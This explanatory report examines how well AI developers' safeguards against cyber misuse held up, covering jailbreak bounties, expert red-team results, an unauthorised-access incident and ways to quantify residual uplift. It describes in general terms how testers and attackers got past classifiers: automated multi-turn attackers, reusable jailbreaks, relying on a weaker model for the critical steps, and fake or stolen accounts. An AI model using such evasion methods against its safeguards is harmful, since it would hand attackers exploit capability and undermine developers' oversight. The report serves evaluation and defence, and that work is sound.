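Anthropic does not expect to prevent every jailbreak. When it launched Fable 5, it said it aimed to make the remaining ones slow and costly enough that it could detect and stop them before anyone used them at scale. Success therefore depends on how quickly Anthropic learns of new jailbreaks, as well as on how many exist.

Anthropic has long paid bounties to people who report universal jailbreaks. It also looks for jailbreaks that nobody reports, and in 2025 was already hiring outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and leaked credentials. OpenAI runs a rapid-response programme around the clock. A later change could undo a repair, so OpenAI also retests jailbreaks from earlier testing to check that its safeguards still cover them.

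Repairing a safeguard usually means retraining a classifier. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that after the bypass in June, Anthropic trained a classifier that stopped the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. That figure applies only to that technique, and a new technique would require another repair.

Developers also have to decide which jailbreak reports are urgent. A jailbreak that unlocks one mildly risky answer doesn't justify the same response as one that unlocks a whole attack. OpenAI is working with other companies on a common rating for jailbreaks. Anthropic announced a similar proposal in its *Newsroom* with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners when Fable 5 returned in July.

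### The unauthorised access to Mythos Preview

Access control failed on the first day of Anthropic's first restricted release. On 21 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had got into Mythos Preview on 7 April, the day it was announced, and had used it regularly since. Bloomberg relied on an unnamed person familiar with the matter and on documents it had viewed. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) reported that screenshots and a live demonstration supported the account.

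One member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) recounted in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* that the group also guessed where the model was located, with help from details of Anthropic's past practices that hackers had earlier taken from Mercor, an AI training company. The group had reportedly not used the model for cyberattacks. The Next Web reported that Anthropic had found no evidence that the access extended beyond the contractor's environment or affected Anthropic's core systems.

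The case is a serious failure even though no damage came to light. Anthropic did not block Glasswing partners' requests to Mythos Preview, so access control was the main barrier to misuse and may have been the only one the group faced. The group reportedly still had access two weeks after the launch. Anthropic's statement that it was investigating "a report" suggests that it learned of the access from outside rather than from its own monitoring.

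David Lindner, a security chief at the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was "bound to happen", since thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. He also concluded that China must already have got in, but that was a guess. His point about numbers is stronger and applies to the later programmes too, because each new member adds people whom the developer has to trust and whose accounts an attacker could steal.

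Under Anthropic's current rules, the caps on users and the background checks in the higher tiers reduce the number of people who could leak access. But these rules apply to customers, and the April group got in through one of Anthropic's own suppliers.

### Attackers who pass the checks

False identities are easiest to use at the lowest level of access. Anthropic says that companies trying to copy its models often use thousands of fake accounts. An attacker can use the same method to spread a task over many ordinary Fable accounts, or to replace those that Anthropic closes. The verified tiers make this harder by requiring a photo ID and a selfie, but an attacker could still recruit someone with genuine documents, or set up a small testing firm and wait a year. The checks can also malfunction. OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process, removed access from the affected individual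 Blue accounts and asked their owners to apply again. It did not publish how many accounts were affected or how long the fault lasted.

An attacker who steals an account avoids the identity check. OpenAI's security keys make it much harder to take over an individual Daybreak account with a stolen password. Anthropic requires members of its programme to replace their API keys, the codes that let software use the model, at least every seven days, so a stolen key works for at most a week. From 15 December, it will no longer allow long-lived keys in Defense Access either. Neither measure helps much if the attacker controls a computer where an approved user is already signed in. That is one reason to require company-controlled devices, as Anthropic does in its two higher tiers.

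A vetted insider has a real identity, a secure account and a job that explains the requests. Anthropic asks in-house red teams to confirm that someone with authority over a system approves each test in advance, but the model cannot reliably check that the system it is testing is the one in the approval. The conversation may look much the same when an employee switches from an authorised target to an unauthorised one. Employers are often better placed than Anthropic to notice the switch, because they know which tests they ordered. This is a reason to send flags to the customer, provided that the person who receives them is not the one misusing the model.

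Later review also can't prevent harm that happens before it. Suppose an attacker uses Fable to break into one company a day, and Anthropic detects the pattern and closes the account on the tenth day. If the attacker planned to break into 50 companies, the closure stops the campaign after ten, unless the attacker has another account ready. But if the attacker needed only one working exploit and got it on the first day, they still have it after the account is closed.

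## How is the uplift that remains measured?

Residual uplift is the difference between how much harm attackers can do with the public version and how much they could do without it. The system card for Claude Fable 5 doesn't directly report either amount for cyberattacks. It mostly reports scores for Claude Mythos 5 and older models, so readers have to infer from those what Fable 5 adds.

### Four quantities

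People arguing about whether Fable 5 is dangerous often quote a figure for one of these quantities as if it measured another.

| Quantity | Meaning for Fable 5 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Full capability | What the model can do with its safeguards off | Tests of Mythos 5 |
| Safeguarded capability | What a user can get from the model with its safeguards on | Tests of Fable 5, including attempts to evade the safeguards |
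| Fallback capability | What Claude Opus 4.8 can do when it takes over a blocked request | Tests of Opus 4.8 |
| Outside baseline | What attackers can do with everything else available to them | Tests of other models and tools, and estimates of attackers' own skill |

Residual uplift is safeguarded capability minus the outside baseline. Full capability minus the outside baseline is what an attacker would gain by using Mythos 5, for example through a stolen account. It is also the most that Fable 5 could add if its safeguards failed completely.

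Anyone can use Opus 4.8 directly, so an attacker who asks Fable 5 for an exploit and gets an answer from Opus 4.8 gains nothing over one who asks Opus 4.8 in the first place. But Opus 4.8 may itself help attackers more than a search engine does. At the launch, Anthropic gave search engines as its example of a baseline. In the system card, it compared Fable 5 with Opus 4.8, which is a much easier comparison to pass. If a developer always compares a new model with its previous one, each release can show little uplift while the total uplift grows.

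### What the tests of Mythos 5 found

Anthropic ran four main cyber tests on Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8, with the safeguards off for both.

| Test | Task | Measure | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox 147 | Turn known crashes in the browser into a working exploit | Trials with a full exploit | 88.4% | 8.8% |
| ExploitBench | Build an exploit for a known flaw in the V8 engine | Average flags captured, out of 16 | 10.75 | 5.56 |
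| OSS-Fuzz | Find a flaw in open-source software without hints, and develop it | Targets with a score of 0.4 or more | 32.4% | 18.2% |
| CyberGym | Trigger a known flaw from a general description | Flaws reproduced at the first try | 83.8% | 78.1% |

The Firefox test is the same one that Anthropic gave Mythos Preview in April, again without the browser's sandbox. The model has to work out which crashes are useful, then write an exploit that reads a secret and copies it elsewhere. It gets half marks for taking control of a register, one of the processor's small stores of data. Opus 4.8 got at least half marks in 68.8% of trials and wrote a full exploit in about one in eight of those. Mythos 5 got at least half marks in 225 of 250 trials and wrote a full exploit in 221. Most of the difference between the two models is therefore in how often they get from controlling a register to a full exploit.

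ExploitBench shows the same thing, though less clearly in its average score. The model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw. Programs check each step of the exploit and vary the memory layout so that a memorised address doesn't count. Opus 4.8 captures about half as many flags on average as Mythos 5. But in its later system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic also counted complete exploits, which let the attacker run any code. Across 410 runs, Mythos 5 produced 132 of these and Opus 4.8 produced two. The count of complete exploits is the better guide to uplift, because a partial exploit is of little use to an attacker who needs a working one.

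OSS-Fuzz is an internal Anthropic test named after a Google project for automatically testing open-source software. It covers about 830 starting points in 228 projects. A model scores 0.2 for causing a memory error, 0.4 for making the program write data where it shouldn't, and 1.0 for taking over what the program does next. Mythos 5 reached the top score on 13 targets, while Opus 4.8 never scored above 0.6.

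Anthropic's figures conflict on how good Opus 4.8 is at the earlier stage of finding flaws. The Fable 5 system card says Opus 4.8 caused at least a memory error on 61.5% of targets, compared with 80.0% for Mythos 5. The Opus 5 system card gives 38.5% for Opus 4.8. The two Opus 4.8 figures add up to 100%, so one of the cards has probably reported the share of failures by mistake. Mythos 5 leads by 18.5 or 41.5 percentage points, depending on which figure is right.

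Mythos 5 leads Opus 4.8 by only 5.7 points on CyberGym, which has 1,507 tasks. Opus 4.8 can already do well at reproducing a flaw that someone else has found and described. The test may also have been too easy to separate the models. Mythos 5 made the target program crash in 99.4% of tasks and Opus 4.8 in 95.7%, and Anthropic soon dropped CyberGym because the best models scored near the maximum. Still, the contrast with Firefox is so large that a ceiling effect is unlikely to explain all of it. Mythos 5 adds a lot to an attacker's ability to build exploits and much less to the ability to reproduce known flaws.

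None of these tests is an attack on a defended organisation. The UK government's AI Security Institute comes closer by testing models on simulated networks. In its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps in an attack on a corporate network, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. It finished the whole attack, which the institute thinks would take a person 20 hours, in three of ten attempts. But the model started with access to the network and was not penalised for actions that would set off alarms, so the institute could not tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

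The institute later built a similar range with some basic defences, such as antivirus software on every machine. Mythos 5 reached step 21 of 23, and no model had finished the range by the time the institute tested Opus 5. These ranges could also understate what attackers can do. Mythos Preview's results were still improving at the institute's limit of 100 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes) per attempt, and a rich attacker could pay for more.

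### How the baseline changes the answer

Anthropic released Opus 5 between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Mythos 5's underlying ability did not change, but its lead over the best Opus model shrank.

| Model, with safeguards off | Firefox 147: trials with a full exploit | ExploitBench: complete exploits in 410 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 8.8% | 2 |
| Opus 5 | 52.4% | 99 |
| Mythos 5 | 88.4% | 132 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 98.0% | 222 |

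On the Firefox test, Mythos 5 leads Opus 4.8 by 79.6 percentage points and Opus 5 by 36. On the institute's corporate network test, it has no lead over Opus 5, which finished the attack in eight of ten attempts to Mythos 5's six. The institute told Anthropic that it considered the two models similarly capable of attacking small, weakly secured networks. Measured uplift therefore depends on the task as well as the baseline, so any estimate of it needs to specify both.

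CyScenarioBench, a test from the security company Irregular, measures whether a model can plan and carry out an attack in several stages. In the autumn, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.6% on it without safeguards, higher than Mythos 5.1, the restricted model released in September, which scored 61.7%. Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3%. The same table lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber at 61%, but that score can't be used to rank it against Anthropic's models because each company's score comes from different tasks.

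The proper comparison is between what attackers can get out of Fable 5 and what they can get out of Opus 5 when both models have their safeguards on and attackers are free to evade them. Opus 5 scored 52.4% with its safeguards off, but the public gets it with classifiers much like Fable 5's, so using that score as the outside baseline makes the residual uplift look smaller than it is. The Opus 4.8 figures have the same problem, because that model also has some cyber safeguards. If anyone can download a model's weights, the baseline should include something close to its full capability, because users can run it without outside filters and try to train away its refusals.

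The baseline also depends on the attacker. An intelligence agency that employs people to write browser exploits has less to gain from Mythos 5 than a criminal who has never written one. A single figure for residual uplift would have to average over such different attackers, so it might not be accurate for any of them.

### The claim that Fable 5 gives no cyber uplift over Opus 4.8

Anthropic bases this claim on its cyber tests, in which the classifiers fired consistently. It did not report separate scores for Fable 5 because it considered the two models' performance on cyber tasks so similar.

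The best published evidence is ExploitBench, where the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs. The model made five attempts at each of 41 flaws in each of two modes. In one mode it worked without interruption, and in the other it was prompted to keep trying if it stopped early. Anthropic did not say how far the model got in the three unflagged runs, which may not have been far.

A more important limit is that nobody in these tests tried to evade the safeguards. The test prompts are open requests for an exploit, which a competent attacker would not make. The tests therefore support only the conclusion that Fable 5 gives no uplift over Opus 4.8 to someone who asks for an attack in plain terms. That rules out the easiest kind of misuse, by people with no skill at jailbreaking. Anthropic's claim is broader, and whether it is true depends on how often determined attackers get past the safeguards.

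Anthropic repeated the claim for Fable 5.1 in September, again with Opus 4.8 as the comparison. The claim was harder to defend this time, because Fable 5.1 allows searches of source code, and the argument that relies on classifiers firing can't apply to those. It is easier to defend if the comparison is the newer Opus 5, which the public could already use for such searches. On OSS-Fuzz, Mythos 5.1 caused at least a memory error on 78.7% of targets and Opus 5 on 79.4%.

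Counting blocked requests doesn't measure the remaining uplift either. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests than its predecessor in early tests. Anthropic says the model's safeguards are as strong as before, but a laxer classifier would also block fewer requests, so testers would have to check that claim with disguised harmful requests.

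### What a few escapes would do to the average

An illustration shows how much depends on the share of attempts that escape. Suppose many attackers ask Fable 5 for Firefox exploits, and call the share of attempts that escape the safeguards p. Assume that an attempt that escapes succeeds as often as Mythos 5 did in the test, and that every other attempt succeeds as often as Opus 4.8 did. Then:

average success (%) = 8.8 × (1 − p) + 88.4 × p = 8.8 + 79.6p

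If nothing escapes, the average is 8.8% and Anthropic's claim holds exactly. If one attempt in twenty escapes (p = 0.05), the average rises to about 12.8%. If half escape, it is 48.6%. These figures are not estimates of what Fable 5 users achieve, because the formula ignores Opus 4.8's own safeguards and assumes that a disguised request gets the model's full ability, when the disguise might interfere with the work.

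In the formula, p is a share of single attempts at a long and difficult exploit. To measure it, testers would have to attack Fable 5's safeguards on the Firefox tasks themselves, with the effort and skill of the attackers in question. In one of Anthropic's published tests, an automated attacker got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of short cyber tasks. That figure is a share of tasks, not attempts, and the attacker could spend up to 400 turns on each task, trying again whenever it was blocked. Many of the tasks were also simple, some no harder than encrypting files on another computer. A long task gives the classifiers many more chances to notice something, which would make p lower than 5%, but a human expert might be better than the automated attacker at finding a way through, which would make it higher. The three unflagged runs on ExploitBench can't supply p either, because nobody was trying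 to evade the safeguards in them.

Even a correct p would not show how successful bypasses are distributed among attackers. With 100 attackers and a p of 0.05, every attempt might have the same 5% chance of getting past the safeguards, or five attackers might have a bypass that always works while the other 95 have none. The average success rate is 12.8% in both cases, but in the second, five people have effectively unrestricted access to Mythos 5 for this task. They can plan around it, they trigger few alerts, and they can pass the method on, so p may rise quickly until Anthropic finds out. For this reason, Anthropic worries more about universal jailbreaks than about those that unlock a single task.

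### Trials that compare people with and without a model

The model works alone in the Firefox and ExploitBench tests. Real misuse involves a person, who may be too inexperienced to use what the model produces or skilled enough to help it when it gets stuck. A human uplift trial measures what people achieve with the model's help.

In the simplest design, researchers recruit people with similar skills and randomly assign them to two groups. Both groups get the same task, time and ordinary tools, but only one gets the model. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use a model may also be better at the task. Graders then score the work without knowing which group it came from. If the groups are otherwise alike, the difference in their results is the uplift.

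Researchers set the baseline by deciding what the group without the model may use. If that group has only a search engine, the trial measures uplift over a search engine. If it can also use other AI models, the measured uplift will usually be smaller, and the comparison will be closer to the choice a real attacker faces in 2026.

To measure residual uplift, a trial would need a group that uses the public version with its safeguards on. Three groups would be better: one with other tools only, one that also has Fable 5, and one that also has Mythos 5. The gap between the first two groups would be the residual uplift, and the gap between the Fable and Mythos groups would be the help that the safeguards removed. The Fable group would need to include people who know how to jailbreak models and have a reason to try. Otherwise the trial, like the benchmarks, would measure only what happens when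 people ask openly.

Small trials measure uplift imprecisely. Suppose four of 20 people finish a task without the model and nine of 20 finish it with the model. The measured uplift is 25 percentage points, but by the usual rough calculation, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −3 to 53 points, so the result is consistent with anything from no uplift to a very large one. A developer could truthfully report "no statistically significant uplift" from such a trial, but the result would be weak evidence that there was none. With 200 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would narrow to about 16 to 34 points.

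A cheaper method is to give every participant the model and ask what they could have done without it. Anthropic did this in biology exercises with Mythos 5.2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages from the model's system card that include participants' views on whether they could have finished without the model in the 16 hours allowed, and graders' estimates of how many working days the same results would have taken without it. Both are guesses about something that didn't happen, and people who have just seen a model do a job quickly may overestimate or underestimate how long it would have taken them.

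Trials with a proper control group have limits too. The participants are volunteers, not criminals, and researchers can't ask them to carry out a real attack. A simulated network is a fairly close substitute for a real one, but substitutes in biology have to be less realistic. Most trials can last only hours or days, while a serious attacker might persist for months. The results also become outdated quickly, because both the model and the tools in the control group change. The more of the work a model can do unaided, the less a trial with ordinary volunteers shows about an attacker who runs hundreds of copies at once.

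### From red-team effort to an estimate of risk

A developer has to decide whether to release a model before anyone knows what attackers will do with it. It can organise the evidence as a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes two kinds for misuse: an inability case, which is an argument that the model can't do the harmful thing, and a control case, which is an argument that safeguards prevent people from using a harmful ability the model does have. Mythos 5's scores rule out an inability case for exploit development, so Fable 5 needs a control case.

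Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) gave a quantitative example of a control case in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. They express the strength of safeguards as the time an attacker needs to get past them, because an attacker who has to spend weeks looking for jailbreaks may give up, even if every safeguard can eventually be beaten.

Experts write a set of requests for the developer that represent the steps towards some serious harm. A red team then tries to get useful answers to all of them while the safeguards are on. Each answer gets a score from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the model would give without safeguards. For each tester, the developer plots a curve of the number of requests fulfilled against the time spent evading the safeguards. Testers keep their accounts when they do something that would normally lead to a ban, but the developer adds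 a separate team's estimate of the time an attacker would need to get a new account.

The developer then feeds these curves into a model of attackers' behaviour. For any situation, the expected harm per year is:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here, a is the number of attempts per year and D is the damage that a successful attempt does. The function p(t) is the chance of success for someone who spends time t on an attempt (a different p from the one in the Firefox illustration), and f(t) describes how much time people are willing to spend. The uplift is R with the safeguarded assistant minus R with no assistant. Safeguards change p(t). If an attacker makes Q requests per day, r requests take r/Q days without safeguards and r/Q + E(r) days with them, where E(r) is the evasion time from the red team's curves. Attackers therefore take longer to reach the same chance of success, and some give up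 before then.

In a hypothetical example, 100 people a year start an attempt that takes 60 requests, made at three a day. Each person who persists to the end has a 10% chance of success.

| Situation | Days needed | People who persist | Expected successes per year | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI assistant | 100 | 2 | 0.2 | – |
| Assistant without safeguards | 20 | 30 | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Safeguards that cost 40 days to evade | 60 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
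| Safeguards with one reusable bypass, found in 5 days | 25 | 25 | 2.5 | 2.3 |

The safeguards in the third row remove almost 90% of the uplift even though attackers can beat all of them. In the last row, a single reusable bypass restores most of it. The shape of the evasion curve shows whether an attacker has to do new work for each request or only once, which the average success rate in the Firefox illustration did not show.

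Clymer and colleagues also use the model to estimate how quickly a developer must react to a jailbreak. In one simulation, a universal jailbreak suddenly makes the safeguards useless, but the risk takes about three months to rise above the developer's limit because attackers still need time to carry out their attempts. A developer who promises to fix the problem or restrict access within one month would be in time. That month starts only when the developer learns of the jailbreak, so bug bounties and monitoring, which can reveal jailbreaks, are part of the argument.

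The authors acknowledge that this is a toy model with very uncertain inputs. Experts have to guess how many people would attempt an attack, how long they would persist and how much damage they would do, and the estimate can be no better than those guesses. The model covers only novices, people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. It treats the number of attempts as fixed, although a tool that makes attacks easier might well attract more attackers. It also treats attempts as independent, although attackers share jailbreaks. The authors accept that some of their assumptions are false but argue that a developer can compensate by choosing cautious values.

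Cyberattacks with a model like Mythos 5 fit these assumptions badly. Many of the attackers who worry Anthropic are well-funded professionals, and a red team that outperforms novices may not outperform them. It is also hard to write a set of requests that represents the many ways to do harm with a computer. The paper suggests choosing test tasks that are especially easy, or close to harmless work, on the reasoning that attackers who can't get past the safeguards on these tasks probably can't on others. It leaves open the harder problem of speed. In its model, an attempt takes at least two weeks. In the institute's tests, Mythos 5 could take over a small simulated network in a single run, and an attacker who got past Fable 5's safeguards for one such run could finish long before a developer with a month to respond had to act.

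## How well did the safeguards hold in testing?

In pre-launch tests, Claude Fable 5's safeguards stopped nearly every attempt to make the model carry out a complete cyberattack. Expert testers still got answers to individual attack questions within hours, and one firm got a working browser exploit from a stand-in model with almost the same safeguards. Testers of Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra reported fewer clear successes, but Anthropic and OpenAI count successes differently, so the results are hard to compare.

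### The test tasks

Most of the testers worked on tasks that Anthropic wrote to resemble real attacks. The tasks included exploiting flaws, writing ransomware and worms, and taking over a target system. They ranged in length from a few actions to a long series. Anthropic chose tasks that two older models, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, could usually complete, so that if a tester failed, it was probably because of the safeguards rather than the model's lack of skill.

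The tasks therefore measure how hard it is to get past the safeguards, but provide little evidence of what an attacker could do afterwards. A method that works on an easy task might fail on the long, difficult work that distinguishes Mythos 5 from other models.

Anthropic looked for task-specific jailbreaks, which get the model to complete one task, and universal jailbreaks, which unblock most or all cyber tasks. Anthropic expected its classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts.

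### Results before the launch of Fable 5

| Tester | Target | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per task | Completed 5% of short tasks |
| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts | Two task-specific jailbreaks, no universal one |
| Private bounty | Fable 5 | About 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two more days | Single answers, then some multi-step actions; no reliable completion of long tasks |
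| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days adapting an earlier method, and about five more seeking a universal jailbreak | One browser exploit and some simpler tasks; no universal jailbreak |
| 10a Labs | Not specified | About 20 hours on one ransomware task | No success |
| ALICE | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Not specified | No task completed |
| Unnamed partner | Fable 5 | Single requests, with and without 30 public jailbreaks | No harmful request answered |

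Anthropic's automated attacker was a version of Opus 4.7 without safeguards. It got Opus 4.7 to complete 73% of the tasks and Opus 4.8 to complete 57%, both with their ordinary safeguards on, but it got Fable 5 to complete only 5%. Because the attacker was the same each time, this is good evidence that Fable 5's new safeguards are much harder to get past than those on earlier public models.

Anthropic does not regard the remaining 5% as a significant weakness, since some of the tasks are simple and dual-use. The figure also depends on the attacker's skill. The attacker in this test, Opus 4.7, was weaker than the model it attacked, and a real attacker might use a stronger model or combine one with human expertise.

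### The bounties

Anthropic ran the bounties with Gray Swan, an AI red-teaming company. Participants worked in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, on Gray Swan's website. They could write the model's standing instructions and connect other tools, including other AI models, but the model under test had to do the key intellectual work.

Anthropic estimates that the public bounty's 100,000 attempts took on the order of 1,000 hours, or about six months of full-time work for one person. The average attempt took about 36 seconds, so most were probably quick tries. Both successes were on simpler, more dual-use tasks.

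The private bounty tested Fable 5 itself, but on a much smaller scale. Participants had to pass identity checks, and the competition was short. It was so difficult that Anthropic began paying testers by the hour to keep them engaged. People have little reason to keep trying for a prize that nobody wins, so some of the 2,000 failures may reflect low effort as well as strong safeguards.

Participants in both bounties lacked some advantages that a real attacker would have. They had no API access, so they could not run highly automated attacks, and they could not return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. Anthropic's own automated attacker could do both. The public bounty also used Opus 4.8 as a stand-in for Fable 5, with the same classifier but a probe that Anthropic had to train separately.

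### The expert testers

The AI Security Institute (AISI) produced the most informative result, because its experienced staff attacked the final launch version of the safeguards. They used manual and automated methods, and cybersecurity experts also probed the model. Within a few hours, AISI had a jailbreak that got answers to single questions in areas such as finding and exploiting flaws. In about two more days, it extended the jailbreak to longer tasks, where the model sometimes took several malicious steps but could not reliably be made to complete a whole task. AISI was still testing the model when Anthropic released it, and was working on changes to the jailbreak that might make this possible.

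AISI warned that these times do not measure how robust Fable 5 is relative to other models. AISI had a short testing window and spent part of it adapting its methods to long tasks, so it might be faster on a second attempt. But a typical criminal would probably be slower than AISI, because few criminals have its experience of breaking safeguards.

As of late November, AISI's blog had no post with a final result for Fable 5's safeguards. In July, the institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3, but it covered the model's cyber abilities, not any safeguards.

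The partner that Anthropic did not name sent Fable 5 single harmful requests about planning attacks, developing exploits and evading defences, and the model complied with none of them. This result probably differs from AISI's because the partner used publicly known jailbreaks, which a developer can prepare for, while AISI developed its own. Someone who copies a jailbreak from the internet will probably fail against Fable 5, but a skilled team that develops a new one may succeed.

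The most serious result came from Trajectory Labs, a red-teaming firm, which used Opus 4.8 with Fable's safeguards to exploit a flaw in Firefox. The firm had developed its method against an earlier version of the safeguards and took five days to adapt it to the launch version. That figure excludes the original work, so it understates how long the exploit would take someone starting from scratch. The firm's jailbreaks for simpler tasks did not work on other tasks.

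The same method might fail on Fable 5, which has a different probe and might respond differently. If it worked, the attacker would have access to a model that completed Firefox exploits ten times as often as Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's tests. Testing on a stand-in can reveal a weakness in the safeguards without showing how much damage an attacker could do with it on the real model.

Trajectory Labs also spent about five days trying an automated attack method that AISI had published in February and that can produce universal jailbreaks. It found no universal jailbreaks for these safeguards. It did get answers to some single questions and made limited progress on longer tasks, much as AISI had.

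The other two firms had less success. 10a Labs tried various established methods on its ransomware task, and reported that the classifiers reacted not only to suspicious words but also to the overall pattern of an attack once enough of its parts appeared together. ALICE found that the safeguards blocked borderline dual-use requests inconsistently. This matters less than failing to block clearly harmful requests would, because Anthropic blocks many borderline requests only as a safety margin.

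The safeguards were weakest against single questions and strongest against long tasks. This fits the classifiers' training data, which favoured long tasks. The results are less reassuring about a skilled attacker who needs help with only one difficult step.

### Why a universal jailbreak might still exist

None of the testers found a universal jailbreak, but how much that result is worth depends on how hard they looked. Suppose that people like those in the public bounty find universal jailbreaks at a steady average rate of r per hour. The chance that they find none in T hours is:

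P(none) = e^(−rT)

This chance falls to 5% when rT is about 3. After 1,000 hours without a find, a rate as high as three finds per 1,000 hours is therefore still plausible. At that rate, a find would take about 333 hours on average, less than a week's work for a team of ten. The bounty result is consistent with a universal jailbreak that such a team could find in a week, and also with no universal jailbreak existing.

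The steady rate is a simplification. Many of the short attempts probably repeated the same few ideas, so 100,000 attempts may represent far fewer approaches. Experts also build on their earlier work, as AISI did when it extended a jailbreak for single questions to longer tasks, so their chance of success may rise as they continue.

A bounty also reveals only the jailbreaks that people choose to submit. A participant who found a universal jailbreak could keep it to use or sell instead of reporting it for the reward.

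AISI's jailbreak worked on questions from more than one area of cybersecurity, so it was fairly general for single answers. It is not universal by Anthropic's definition because it did not reliably unblock complete tasks, but that matters little to an attacker who only needs answers.

Neither company rules out universal jailbreaks. OpenAI thinks every deep learning model probably has some, and tries to make finding one take considerable time and effort. People can also find new bypasses after a launch. Poireault reported that a technique for getting past Fable 5's safeguards prompted US export controls in June.

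The bounty results show that short attempts through a contest website are very unlikely to defeat these safeguards, so they probably stop most casual attackers, who lack the skill and patience to do better.

### Fable 5.1

Before releasing Fable 5.1 in September, Anthropic ran it and Fable 5 through a revised version of its automated test and found them comparably robust. Anthropic had removed two broken tasks, added seven and improved the checks for cheating, and it ran the test eight times on each model. The tasks included encrypting a victim's files, moving stolen data out of a network and exploiting publicly documented flaws, and a program checked whether the attacker had succeeded. Because the test had changed, Fable 5.1's results can't be compared with the earlier figure of 5%.

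Trajectory Labs tested Fable 5.1 for about 74 hours and sent it more than 6,500 requests. Each task required an exploit for a publicly documented flaw. The firm found no universal jailbreak and never got a complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, but it reported 11 possible breaks across four tasks.

Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and decided that one of the 11 was ordinary defensive work. In the other ten, the testers made only requests that Anthropic's policy allows. Six of those sessions produced no working exploit. In the remaining four, the testers got one, but a second, less capable model supplied the critical steps.

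It is debatable whether those four sessions were failures of the safeguards. Anthropic expects that less capable models would do about as well without Fable 5.1's help, in which case Fable 5.1 added no uplift. It did not report a test of this, such as a comparison with the weaker model working alone. The earlier bounty's rules would have excluded such results because the model under test had not done all the key intellectual work, but a real attacker has no reason to make one model do all of that work.

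Other testers got less. 10a Labs ran more than 6,700 automated and manual prompts without getting anything that an attacker could turn into a weapon. Gray Swan used an automated attacker to ask 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions, and got useful information on only two, both dual-use. Although this looks better than AISI's result for Fable 5, it is not good evidence that Fable 5.1's safeguards are stronger, because AISI used human experts as well as automation. Anthropic's published results for Fable 5.1 came from its own staff and these three firms, with no government tests.

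Changes in policy also affect the count of jailbreaks. Anthropic's policy lets anyone use Fable 5.1 to search source code for flaws. In 24 scenarios with known flaws, Gray Swan's automated attacker got the model to identify flaws and sometimes to write inputs that demonstrated them. Anthropic counted neither as a jailbreak, because its policy permits both. The attacker produced no working exploits.

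Anthropic reported that it had found no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5, Fable 5.1 or Opus 5. It rates the severity of a jailbreak on four scales:

- how far it takes attackers beyond what they can already do
- how many different attack tasks it works on
- how much human effort it takes to turn it into an attack
- how easily an attacker could obtain it

A critical jailbreak would be universal, easy to find and easy to use on a model that offers high uplift. A universal jailbreak that only one expert team knew how to build might not count as critical. Finding no critical jailbreak is therefore a weaker result than finding no universal jailbreak.

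### Changes between versions

A newer version isn't always more robust. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) found that automated attacks succeeded 2.72% of the time on Fable 5 and 8.19% on Fable 5.1. The study, from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence (AI4I), covered many harms besides cyberattacks, and success rates for exploit development and ransomware were near zero on both versions. Franco used a different attacker model for Fable 5.1, which may explain part of the increase.

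Anthropic's own tests of the underlying model also showed a decline, even without jailbreak attempts. The company sent single harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages, without the Claude app's standing instructions. Mythos 5 responded harmlessly to 97.09% of them, compared with 94.67% for the model behind Fable 5.1. With the app's instructions added, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 both reached about 99.5%.

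A model can become more willing to help with harmful requests while the product built on it stays about as safe, if other safeguards make up the difference. This is a reason to test both the model and the complete system. For cyber requests on Fable, the model's own behaviour got worse, so safety depends more on the classifiers.

Anthropic calls the safeguards on Fable 5.2 strong, but the results for Fable 5.1 are only indirect evidence that they are. A new model may respond differently to the same attack, and Fable 5.2's safeguards block far fewer requests than Fable 5.1's.

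### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol, including in longer interactions. Some of its evidence comes from tests of the model without the surrounding safeguards. In one of these tests, Astra refused 91.5% of a fixed set of cyber jailbreak prompts. GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model in the same family, refused 79.8% of the same prompts, so this kind of robustness can vary between models that a company releases in the same month.

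OpenAI also tested its models against attackers that adapt to the model's answers over several turns. A model passes only if it avoids giving harmful help in every one of a given number of attempts, which is demanding because even a small chance of failure adds up. Astra did better than earlier models, and OpenAI had not used these attackers in training, so the improvement probably doesn't come only from practice on the same attacks.

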